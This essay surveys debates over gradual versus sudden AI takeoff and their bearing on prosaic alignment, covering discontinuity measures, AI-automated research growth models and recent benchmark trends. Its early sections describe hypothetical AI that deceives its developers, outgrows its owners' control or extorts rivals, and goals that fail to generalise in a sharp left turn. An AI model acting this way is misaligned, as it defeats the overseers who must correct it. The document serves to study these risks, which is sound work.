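# Gradual versus sudden AI progress and confidence in prosaic alignment

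## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Researchers disagree widely about how hard this will be, and much of that disagreement corresponds to differences in how they expect AI capability to grow. A common view is that the more gradually capability grows, the more confident one should be that improved versions of today's training and oversight methods will keep AI under control, or even that AI will turn out well behaved without special effort. On this view, a sudden jump in capability would undermine that confidence.

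Several words in this inference have more than one meaning. "Gradual" can describe how long a change takes or how even it is, and "hard" can describe a problem or the conditions under which somebody has to solve it. People who argue about the inference often use these words in different senses.

### Prosaic alignment and alignment by default

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the word "prosaic" to AI alignment in 2016. Prosaic AGI is artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do whatever a human mind can) built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Developers take existing kinds of learning algorithm and add computing power, data and a great deal of tuning. Prosaic alignment means aligning advanced AI by extending current machine-learning methods, without a new theory of intelligence. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at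 only "above 10%" at the time, but he thought it should be the largest focus of alignment research, partly because people could start on it straight away.

Prosaic alignment is not necessarily easy. Christiano judged in 2016 that if prosaic AGI arrived the next day, nobody would know how to align it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, needs a measurable reward, and profit is much easier to measure than what a company's shareholders actually want. He imagined an automated firm that maximises profit. It might sell cheaper widgets, but the same competence would help it influence governments and extort rivals, and its owners would have no ready method for making it represent their interests once it had outgrown their control. Prosaic alignment is a bet that research can solve this problem with familiar kinds of tools.

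Alignment by default is a more optimistic position than prosaic alignment. Its supporters expect ordinary development, without extra safety work, to produce AI that probably does not turn against people. A believer in prosaic alignment can still expect a catastrophe if developers skip that work.

Some researchers think that both positions are wrong and that safe AGI requires a far deeper understanding of intelligence than anyone now has. Many of them have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Sammy Martin, an AI governance researcher, uses a finer scale of alignment difficulty, from very easy to impossible, in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023).

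### Speed, shape and jumps

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Takeoff speed refers to how long this takes, and takeoff shape refers to how evenly capability grows. A discontinuity, or jump, is a gain in capability much larger than expected from the earlier trend.

The speed of AI progress and the shape of its curve can vary independently. Suppose the score on some broad test of ability has doubled every three months for years, and keeps doubling at that pace from human level to sixteen times human level. The climb takes one year, and no point on it would surprise anyone who had plotted the curve. Now suppose the same sixteenfold gain takes about ten years and arrives in two releases, each a fourfold leap, with no progress in between. The first climb is fast and smooth, while the second is slow and jumpy. Which one should be called "gradual"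 depends on what the speaker is worried about.

In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that growth can be both smooth and fast. He compares it to the face of Everest, which is continuous, since no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but which one still would not want to ski down. He is discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who modelled AI progress as a function of computing power. Davidson estimated about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. People had called this kind of forecast "slow takeoff", a label Davidson considers a misnomer.

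The label owes much to Christiano (2018), who proposed a test in *Takeoff speeds* to separate his own expectations from those of people who foresaw an abrupt change. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a "slow" takeoff involves faster growth than any living person has seen. The test also mixes speed with shape, because it depends on whether a period of very fast growth comes before a period of extremely fast growth. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, calls the threshold arbitrary and would like the field to rely less on the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff. His objection bears directly on the inference at issue here, because he thinks people easily read other assumptions into "slow takeoff", including that alignment is much easier.

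*Continuity Assumptions* (2022), by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, gives the clearest account of the shape of progress alone. Kulveit starts with two kinds of cliff. One is a step function, which goes from low to high with nothing in between. The other is a very steep curve, which looks like a step from a distance but has points all the way up. If AI progress follows the steep curve, intermediate systems exist at some moment, such as a model that reasons generally but only within limits, or one that tries to deceive its developers but does it badly. If progress is a true step, no such systems ever exist.

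A commenter under the essay tested the distinction with an extreme case, in which a newly invented algorithm goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours without any break in the curve. The commenter saw no practical difference between that and a jump. Kulveit saw one, arguing that developers who control the training run could still notice the climb and stop it. They agreed that the growth was continuous but disagreed about whether continuity helps when growth is that fast, and the answer depends partly on speed.

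Any claim that progress has jumped needs a trend to compare it with, and the same event can look abrupt on one graph but ordinary on another.

### The core of general intelligence

One influential reason to expect a jump is the hypothesis of a core of general intelligence, a single compact set of abilities which, once found, makes a system competent at nearly everything. Under this hypothesis, AI would be useful in some areas but unreliable outside the situations it had trained on until it acquired the core, after which it could work out unfamiliar subjects for itself.

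The main evidence for this comes from human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has argued since the 2000s that AI could outrun human control, points out that natural selection favored hominids who were good at tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. The resulting brain changes, with some added culture, were also enough for nuclear physics and metallurgy. Because evolution adds only a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky infers that a small change to something like a chimpanzee can yield a mind that copes with vastly more domains, and that AI developers could stumble on designs with this property too. Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), adds that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships.

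Nate Soares, also of MIRI, stated the hypothesis most fully in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which compares general capability to a well that systems slide into. Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a common logical structure underlies those lessons. A system trained far enough in any of these ways will at some point begin to work well in domains far from its training. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn". He notes that it does not require an AI to rewrite its own code, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

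The hypothesis bears on alignment through a further claim. According to Soares, the well does not determine what a system is trying to achieve, and nothing comparable pulls the system's goals towards those its developers intended. He therefore expects the good behaviour instilled by training to break down just as capability spreads to new domains. He again compares training to evolution, which "trained" humans to leave descendants, yet humans invented condoms. This further claim is contested, and it is separable from the hypothesis. Someone could believe in a compact core of intelligence and still think that well-trained goals would survive its discovery. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do.

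### The two camps

Yudkowsky and Soares represent the camp that expects a sharp change, and Christiano represents the camp that expects a steep but continuous climb. Both camps expect AI to become enormously powerful. As Christiano wrote in *Takeoff speeds*, they disagree mostly about what happens before then. He expects weaker AI to have already transformed the world by the time anyone builds the strongest kind, while the other camp expects the world to look fairly ordinary just before that point.

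His argument rests on two premises. The first is that a slightly worse AGI will come before AGI itself, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. The second is that this slightly worse AGI would have nearly as large an effect. He grants that nuclear weapons are a big exception to the historical pattern and regards the comparison of humans with chimpanzees as the best argument against him. He answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so many easy improvements were not made until selection happened to favour them. He argues that AI companies work directly on making their systems useful, so they would make such improvements along the way.

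Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question on a Discord server in September 2021 and left a long transcript. Christiano predicted that AI would gradually become more useful in each domain, roughly match human output, and then take about a year to double its impact, whereas the rival view implied weeks. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large speed-up in programming well before any catastrophe. He also expected investment in AI to reach the order of trillions of dollars, so that no single laboratory could leap ahead of everyone else as DeepMind had done with the game of Go.

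Yudkowsky replied that an industry on that scale, before the decisive breakthrough, sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He predicted that world output would stay close to its usual trend until the world ended abruptly. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep early AI from showing up in the economy, while an AI able to destroy humanity would not need regulatory approval. He did not deny that precursors would exist, but he argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology has nowhere near 95% of the effect. He gave the example of a nuclear pile, in which the reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grows without limit if each is 1.001 times the size.

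Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find bets on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky said his more confident views were about what happens late in the process, and he had less to say about the turbulent early period. Neither man's view was as extreme as its label suggests. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano also told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people, for some unrelated reason, chose not to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

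The word "discontinuity" doesn't describe the MIRI side's view well. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reports Soares saying that the central question is whether most of the improvement in early AGI comes from existing systems moving along their curves or from new systems that come online with much steeper ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, learned without any great leap in its own training, but it was a rebuilt design on a steeper curve than its predecessor, AlphaGo. Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, replied that she had always meant this kind of thing, one system doing much better than the one before it. Much of the disagreement over "jumps" is therefore about which curve to look at.

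### Intrinsic and practical difficulty

The intrinsic difficulty of alignment is how hard the problem itself is. Its practical difficulty is how hard the problem is to solve in the time and conditions available. Suppose aligning a certain kind of system would take the whole field five years of work. That is the intrinsic difficulty, and it is the same whether the field has ten years or two. The practical difficulty also depends on the deadline and on conditions such as whether researchers can practise on similar systems first.

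One person's views on the two can differ widely. Soares is among the best-known pessimists, yet he denies that he finds alignment extraordinarily difficult technically. He regards it as "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", of the sort that humanity has solved many times. His pessimism comes from the circumstances. He expects an accidental catastrophe within a few years of general intelligences arriving, so people probably have to master the subject before they have spent much time with such systems, and he thinks almost nobody is working on the parts that matter. Christiano's relative optimism is partly about the problem itself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he gives an argument that does not depend on how fast AI arrives. He reasons that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a century or provably impossible, which inclines him to think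 that the problems of AI safety are reasonably likely to be easy.

There are therefore two ways to argue from gradual progress to confidence in prosaic alignment. The first argument is that gradual growth reduces the practical difficulty by giving people more time and better conditions for the work. This argument depends heavily on speed. The second is that gradual growth is a sign of an intrinsically easier problem, in which methods that work on weaker systems keep working on stronger ones. That argument depends mainly on shape. Someone who expects a smooth takeoff lasting six months could accept the second argument but get very little comfort from the first.

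## What a jump is measured against

Whether AI progress looks smooth on a graph can depend on the choice of either axis, so the claim that "AI progress will be continuous" means very little until the speaker names the axes. People arguing about takeoff use three comparisons. Some compare a new system with the past trend in some measure of performance. Some compare capability with the inputs that produced it, such as computing power and research effort. Others ask how much changes per month or year.

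### Years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, Grace's forecasting project, measures a jump against the past trend. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of past progress it represents. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new version now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts takes note of discontinuities of at least ten years and calls those over a hundred "large".

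This works for ships, explosives and chess programs, but it requires choosing what the old trend was. AI Impacts normally assumes a straight line or an exponential, judges the fit by eye, and starts a new trend after two surprises in a row. The choice of trend can greatly change the results. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876, and finds eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years on the usual assumptions, but none above ten years on a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

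How sudden a jump looks depends as much on the measure as on the progress itself. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the previous trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead when compared with structures still standing at the time. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign, based on weak evidence, that they made explosives more cost-effective.

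Counting in years has two drawbacks for anyone worried about safety. First, it ignores late catch-up. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress in one day, AI Impacts records no discontinuity, although people would have to deal with a century of change at once. Second, the count shrinks when the earlier trend was steep. If a measure had been doubling every three months, a sudden sixteenfold leap would count as only one year of progress. Reaching AI Impacts' ten-year threshold would take a sudden leap of forty doublings, or about a trillionfold. The method suits technologies that improve over decades, but it could easily miss an abrupt change in a faster-moving one.

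### Inputs instead of dates

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. One assumption, which they call approximate continuity, is that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, with no large jumps relative to those inputs. They don't assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time, because they think automated research might speed it up drastically. A footnote adds that a drastic enough acceleration in capability relative to the inputs would also count as a jump.

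Measuring jumps against inputs makes sense for a developer, who controls many of them. A company knows how much computing power its next training run will use. If capability follows inputs, the company also knows roughly what the next model will be able to do and can prepare for it. DeepMind's plan to test its methods as it goes relies on this.

The word "approximate" leaves room for some surprises, and Shah and colleagues set three limits on them.

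- **Not too large.** A model should not go from being completely incapable of a task to performing it reliably in a single step. The severe harms that they consider require complex plans, and a plan with many steps usually fails if any step fails. A model that has just become able to do something dangerous one time in five gives its developers a warning, and probably cannot yet carry out the whole plan.
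- **Not too frequent.** A company can respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but this is too expensive to be the normal way of working. The less predictable capabilities are, the wider the safety margin every model needs, and at some point no company could afford the margin.
- **Not too general.** A sudden gain should stay within a narrow skill. A model that abruptly became superb at finding software flaws might still be bad at long-term planning or at avoiding detection, and those weaknesses would limit the damage. A jump in everything at once would remove all the bottlenecks together.

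At the third limit, DeepMind's assumption conflicts most directly with the hypothesis of a core of general intelligence, which predicts a sudden gain across nearly every domain.

These limits are mostly qualitative. Shah and colleagues treat a rise from chance performance to above 90% in one round of scaling as the kind of jump to worry about, but they give no figure for "frequent" or "general", so two people could disagree about whether the same surprise broke the assumption. Whether something counts as a jump can also depend on the input it is measured against. A new way of prompting a model or connecting it to tools may use almost no computation and still raise its abilities considerably. If somebody outside the company found such a trick for a model already on sale, its users would suddenly have capabilities that nobody had tested for safety. The gain would be a jump on a graph against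 computing power, but it may not be one on a graph against research effort, depending on whose research one counts.

### Smooth in effort, explosive in time

The gap between inputs and calendar time becomes very large if AI takes over AI research. DeepMind's researchers illustrate this with a growth model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and that *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) applies to research and development:

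dA/dt = θA^(1−β)I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. I is research input, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes the benefit of adding researchers at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find, so a higher β means each further percentage gain requires more effort.

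While humans do the research, I grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it and the stock of computing power stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so I is proportional to A. Substituting I = cA into the equation gives dA/dt = θc^λ A^(1+λ−β). If λ/β equals 1, growth is exponential. If the ratio is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the model A reaches infinity at a finite date.

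With λ = 1, β = 0.5, all the constants set to 1, and A = 1 at t = 0, the equation becomes dA/dt = A^1.5, and its solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)². The right-hand column below shows E, the total research effort so far.

| Years elapsed | AI efficiency, A | Cumulative effort, E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 6 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 18 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 38 |

The first quadrupling takes a year, the last one in the table takes about five weeks, and at two years the curve is vertical. Plotted against effort, however, the curve is an ordinary parabola, A = (1 + E/2)², with nothing unusual at any point. Progress even gets harder, since the first quadrupling takes 2 units of effort and the last takes 20. Growth explodes over time only because effort arrives faster and faster.

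Shah and colleagues accept this consequence. They think there is a significant chance that expert-level AI researchers would cause a large jump relative to time. They say approximate continuity would still hold, because research effort, an input, would also have accelerated. They add that AI would have to do much of the safety work too, so the change might look closer to trend when measured against the amount of thought put into preparing for it. This is reasonable, but it depends on safety work getting a share of the new labour, and on that labour being trustworthy. It is also little help to anyone whose work AI has not sped up. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law would get through about half of the example's timeline before the first rule took effect.

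The example's ratio of 2 is on the high side. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if the ratio stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But two of the three 90% intervals include 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling. Its 95% interval for the corresponding ratio is 0.45 to 2.52. Chan and colleagues think the historical estimates could be too high because computing power was growing rapidly in the years they cover, while the omission of gains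 made after a model's initial training could make them too low. Nobody can yet tell from these estimates whether the ratio is above or below 1.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas developers build one system and then the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that if each trip around the feedback loop takes some minimum time, the curve never becomes vertical, however large the gain from each trip. The steps can still grow, though. If improvements in the worked example arrive only once every half-year, efficiency goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.4, 4.3, 8.8, 22, 72 and then 380. Getting near 400 takes three and a half years instead of less than two, but the last system is more than five times as efficient as its predecessor. Nobody builds anything in between, even though efficiency still depends smoothly on the inputs. Ord counts larger jumps per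 release among the dangers of AI that improves AI, because society would lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems.

### A predictable upheaval

In 2025, OpenAI said it had changed its mind about continuity. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that releasing each system helps make the next one safe. In the same document, OpenAI forecasts that AI's transformative effects will start within a few years, and that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s.

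A MIRI researcher, writing in a series whose pieces speak only for their authors, found these statements hard to reconcile. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* notes that forecasters normally use "continuous" to mean "on trend", and argues that a transformation on this scale would need new processes, such as AI improving itself, which nobody can predict from existing trends. More importantly, "predictability alone doesn't make the situation safer" if the predicted change is an upheaval. The author suspects that OpenAI really means "slow and gradual", which its own forecast contradicts.

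The contradiction is a little less stark than the reply suggests, because OpenAI says when the changes will begin, not how long they will take. But OpenAI never names an axis, and a series of increasingly useful systems could arrive over a decade or over six months. So the reply is right that continuity alone offers no particular comfort about time. I think predictability is still worth something, since a town that expects a flood can build a levee. Shah and colleagues argue similarly that knowing roughly when a capability will arrive lets a company build defences in advance. How much this helps depends on how much calendar time the warning gives. In the worked example, somebody who knew the exact equation on the first day would still have less than two years.

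Much of the older debate about sudden takeoff was arguably about calendar time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that many of Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments for a fast, discontinuous takeoff equally support a fast, continuous one. DeepMind's researchers agree with Yudkowsky that feedback loops could drastically accelerate progress over calendar time, and disagree with him only about jumps relative to inputs. Progress could become hard to manage even if its curve kept the same shape. Ord points out that if AI made research run ten times faster along the same curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

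### The vertical axis

A gain in height from 100 to 110 metres is the same size as a gain from 140 to 150. AI capability has no unit like the metre. If one model scores 60% on a mathematics test and another scores 40%, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it isn't 50% better in any sense that would hold on a different test. Benchmarks rank models fairly well but are much worse at measuring the distances between them, and the shape of a progress curve depends on those distances.

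Chess is a simple example of the problem. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. As Ord observes, it is equally true that their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, and nothing about chess makes either description the correct one.

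General measures of AI have the same difficulty. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI says the absolute numbers are meaningless, but it treats the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it and a steeper slope should mean faster progress. It warns that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the testing organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. If five points always meant a doubling, a steady gain of 15 points a year would be a straight line on Epoch's graph and eightfold annual growth on METR's.

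The spacing between models on an index like this depends partly on the assumption that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. With the usual curve, going from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% all count as equal gains in ability, but a different curve would space the same models differently. The index can also bend upwards without any change in the underlying rate of progress if test designers start producing tests that are especially good at separating the newest models. The statistical method is meant to correct for this, but the correction relies on the same assumed curve.

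A scoring rule can also produce an apparent jump by itself. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the benchmark gives credit only if all of them are right. As a model's reliability on each step rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, its score rises from about 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. Shah and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that most apparent jumps in one large collection of tests involved multiple-choice or exact-match scoring, and that measures closer to the underlying probabilities gave smoother trends. But Shah and colleagues don't think this settles the matter. Someone who needs the whole task done cares about the all-or-nothing score, and so would someone trying to stop a model from completing a twenty-step attack.

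A measure can even go to infinity because of the scale chosen. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, because it could go to infinity once a model completed every task of the kind METR tests, even if the model still lacked abilities that the tests don't cover.

Stretching the vertical axis cannot change how models rank or fill a true gap where no intermediate system ever existed, so Kulveit's distinction between a very steep slope and a real step still holds. Claims about how large a gain was compared with the trend depend much more on the choice of scale, and they are usually easier to check when they refer to particular tasks. DeepMind's first limit does refer to particular tasks, so anyone can test whether a model that used to fail at something now does it nine times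 out of ten, without agreeing on a scale for intelligence.

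## How smooth AI progress has been

AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies progress abruptly. Its researchers collected examples of abrupt progress and looked for data on those and on related measures. By 2020 they had examined 37 trends, from the spans of bridges to the temperatures at which materials superconduct. In ten cases, a single event clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. These included nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, before which messages crossed the ocean by ship.

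About a third of the trends contained at least one such event. But AI Impacts had looked for technologies with a reputation for sudden jumps, so it treated this share as an upper limit for technology in general. Even in this group, the average trend had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large jump in any given year. The researchers also noticed that the rate of progress often changed after a jump, so the old trend may not simply resume from a higher level.

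AI Impacts then asked whether AI should be an exception. It considered arguments such as the comparison of humans with chimpanzees and the prospect of AI that improves itself, but none convinced it that a large jump was more likely in AI than in other technologies. It still regarded the question as open, partly because many people who had studied it disagreed. In the AI data it had, the best chess program never gained ten years' progress at once between 1984 and 2018, although it gained about four in 2008. AlexNet, the neural network that startled image-recognition researchers in 2012, was not a ten-year jump either, but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

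These results are good evidence that events on the scale of nuclear weapons are rare. But they are weak evidence about smaller surprises that could still catch an AI developer unprepared, because a ten-year threshold suits slower technologies.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Language models provided evidence of smaller surprises. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. The paper plotted scores from several families of models against the computation used in training. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23. If useful abilities could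 appear like this, dangerous ones presumably could too.

Wei and colleagues raised a doubt about their own result, because many of the tests gave no credit for a nearly correct answer, and the probability that a model assigned to the right answer often improved well before its score did. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues turned this doubt into predictions. An answer of several digits resembles a task with many steps, so they expected a score that gives partial credit to rise smoothly. When they rescored each of GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of digits that had to be changed to correct it, most of the abruptness disappeared. With a larger set of questions, they also found that the small models' accuracy had never been zero. By choosing a harsh enough scoring rule, they even made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, which nobody had reported in such networks.

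Wei replied that the harsh rule is often the right one, since a person who asks for 15 plus 23 is not helped by the answer 37, and DeepMind's researchers later made a similar argument. There is also some evidence of abruptness that scoring does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in training. On certain tasks, the models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below some threshold, even with a smooth score.

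For developers, the practical question is whether they can predict a new ability, and sometimes they can. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models. By tracking how this training shifted the point at which an ability appears, they could predict it in models that used up to four times as much computation as any they had tested. This is useful, but it may not cover the gap between one generation of models and the next.

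Later work gives less reason for confidence. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed published attempts to predict test scores from smaller models and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the pattern completely.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed one reason AI skills can seem to appear suddenly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. At each of several sizes, they trained many small networks that differed only in their random starting conditions. Some networks of a given size learned a skill and others did not, with few in between. The proportion that learned it rose smoothly with size, but anyone who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden breakthrough. Frontier developers are in roughly that position because they can rarely afford to run their largest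 training job twice. They can get some warning from a smooth trend in the odds that a skill may appear, but they can't tell which model will have it.

### A faster trend since 2024

Broad measures of capability average over many such surprises, so they ought to be smoother. They have been fairly smooth, but the trend has steepened. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than over the previous two years. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% from October 2024. These changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning and which work through a problem at length before answering.

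Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several descriptions of this change. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. For three of the measures, the ECI, the METR time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best description was two separate straight lines, one for the older kind of model and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data are not enough to tell whether the change was sudden.

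The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, had not accelerated. A model gets only five attempts at each problem, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch AI cautions that there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. It also notes that the three faster measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may be much weaker in work that is harder to check.

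The ECI trend bends in April 2024, but OpenAI did not release o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, until September. The mismatch may arise because a bent line cannot include a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the best-fitting bent line would have to bend some months too early. The same scores can therefore look like a gradual acceleration or a sudden advance, depending on the kind of curve the researcher fits.

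The pace has increased again since then. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had led a year earlier with about 154, so the top score rose about 20 points in a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds tests, so the year-on-year comparison is rough. Within about a week of Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, which suggests the gain did not depend on a discovery only one company had made.

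### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent candidate for a jump by a single model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but made available only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. In the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted a bent line to the scores of its record-setting models and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic put the bend. For the highest ratio, the steep part of the line covers only the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so that ratio depends almost entirely on one model's score.

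Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, gives a simpler comparison. Up to Opus 4.6, the company's best AECI score had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was only 1.0 point above the trend, within the normal scatter. Anthropic (2026) then reported in May that Opus 4.8 had not passed Mythos Preview either. The jump was therefore limited to one model, and Anthropic's other models kept improving at about the usual pace.

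The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes the excess to Mythos Preview's larger size. If he is right, the model was a jump relative to time but perhaps not relative to computation, since Anthropic had simply used more of an input already known to work. Outsiders cannot check this because they have no reliable figure for the model's training computation. Anthropic instead credits specific advances by its human researchers. It says it interviewed the people involved and confirmed that AI had given them no significant help, but concedes that this is the part of its case it can least support publicly.

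The size of the jump is uncertain. Most tests in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few can measure its score precisely, and Anthropic describes the error bars as quite large. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd cites outside estimates that put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index.

The jump is easier to see in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of a model's ability to exploit software flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because testers had tried an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and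 partly because both models scored near the top of the older tests.

The evidence of a jump is weaker for finding flaws, which is a different skill from exploiting them. Across 21 large organisations, serious flaws on record in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, so some of the rise probably came from more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already searched.

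### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn of 2026, people were asking whether Anthropic's overall pace of progress had changed. METR investigated from inside the company and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

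METR's main estimate is that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That amounts to about two years of earlier progress in one. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals'.

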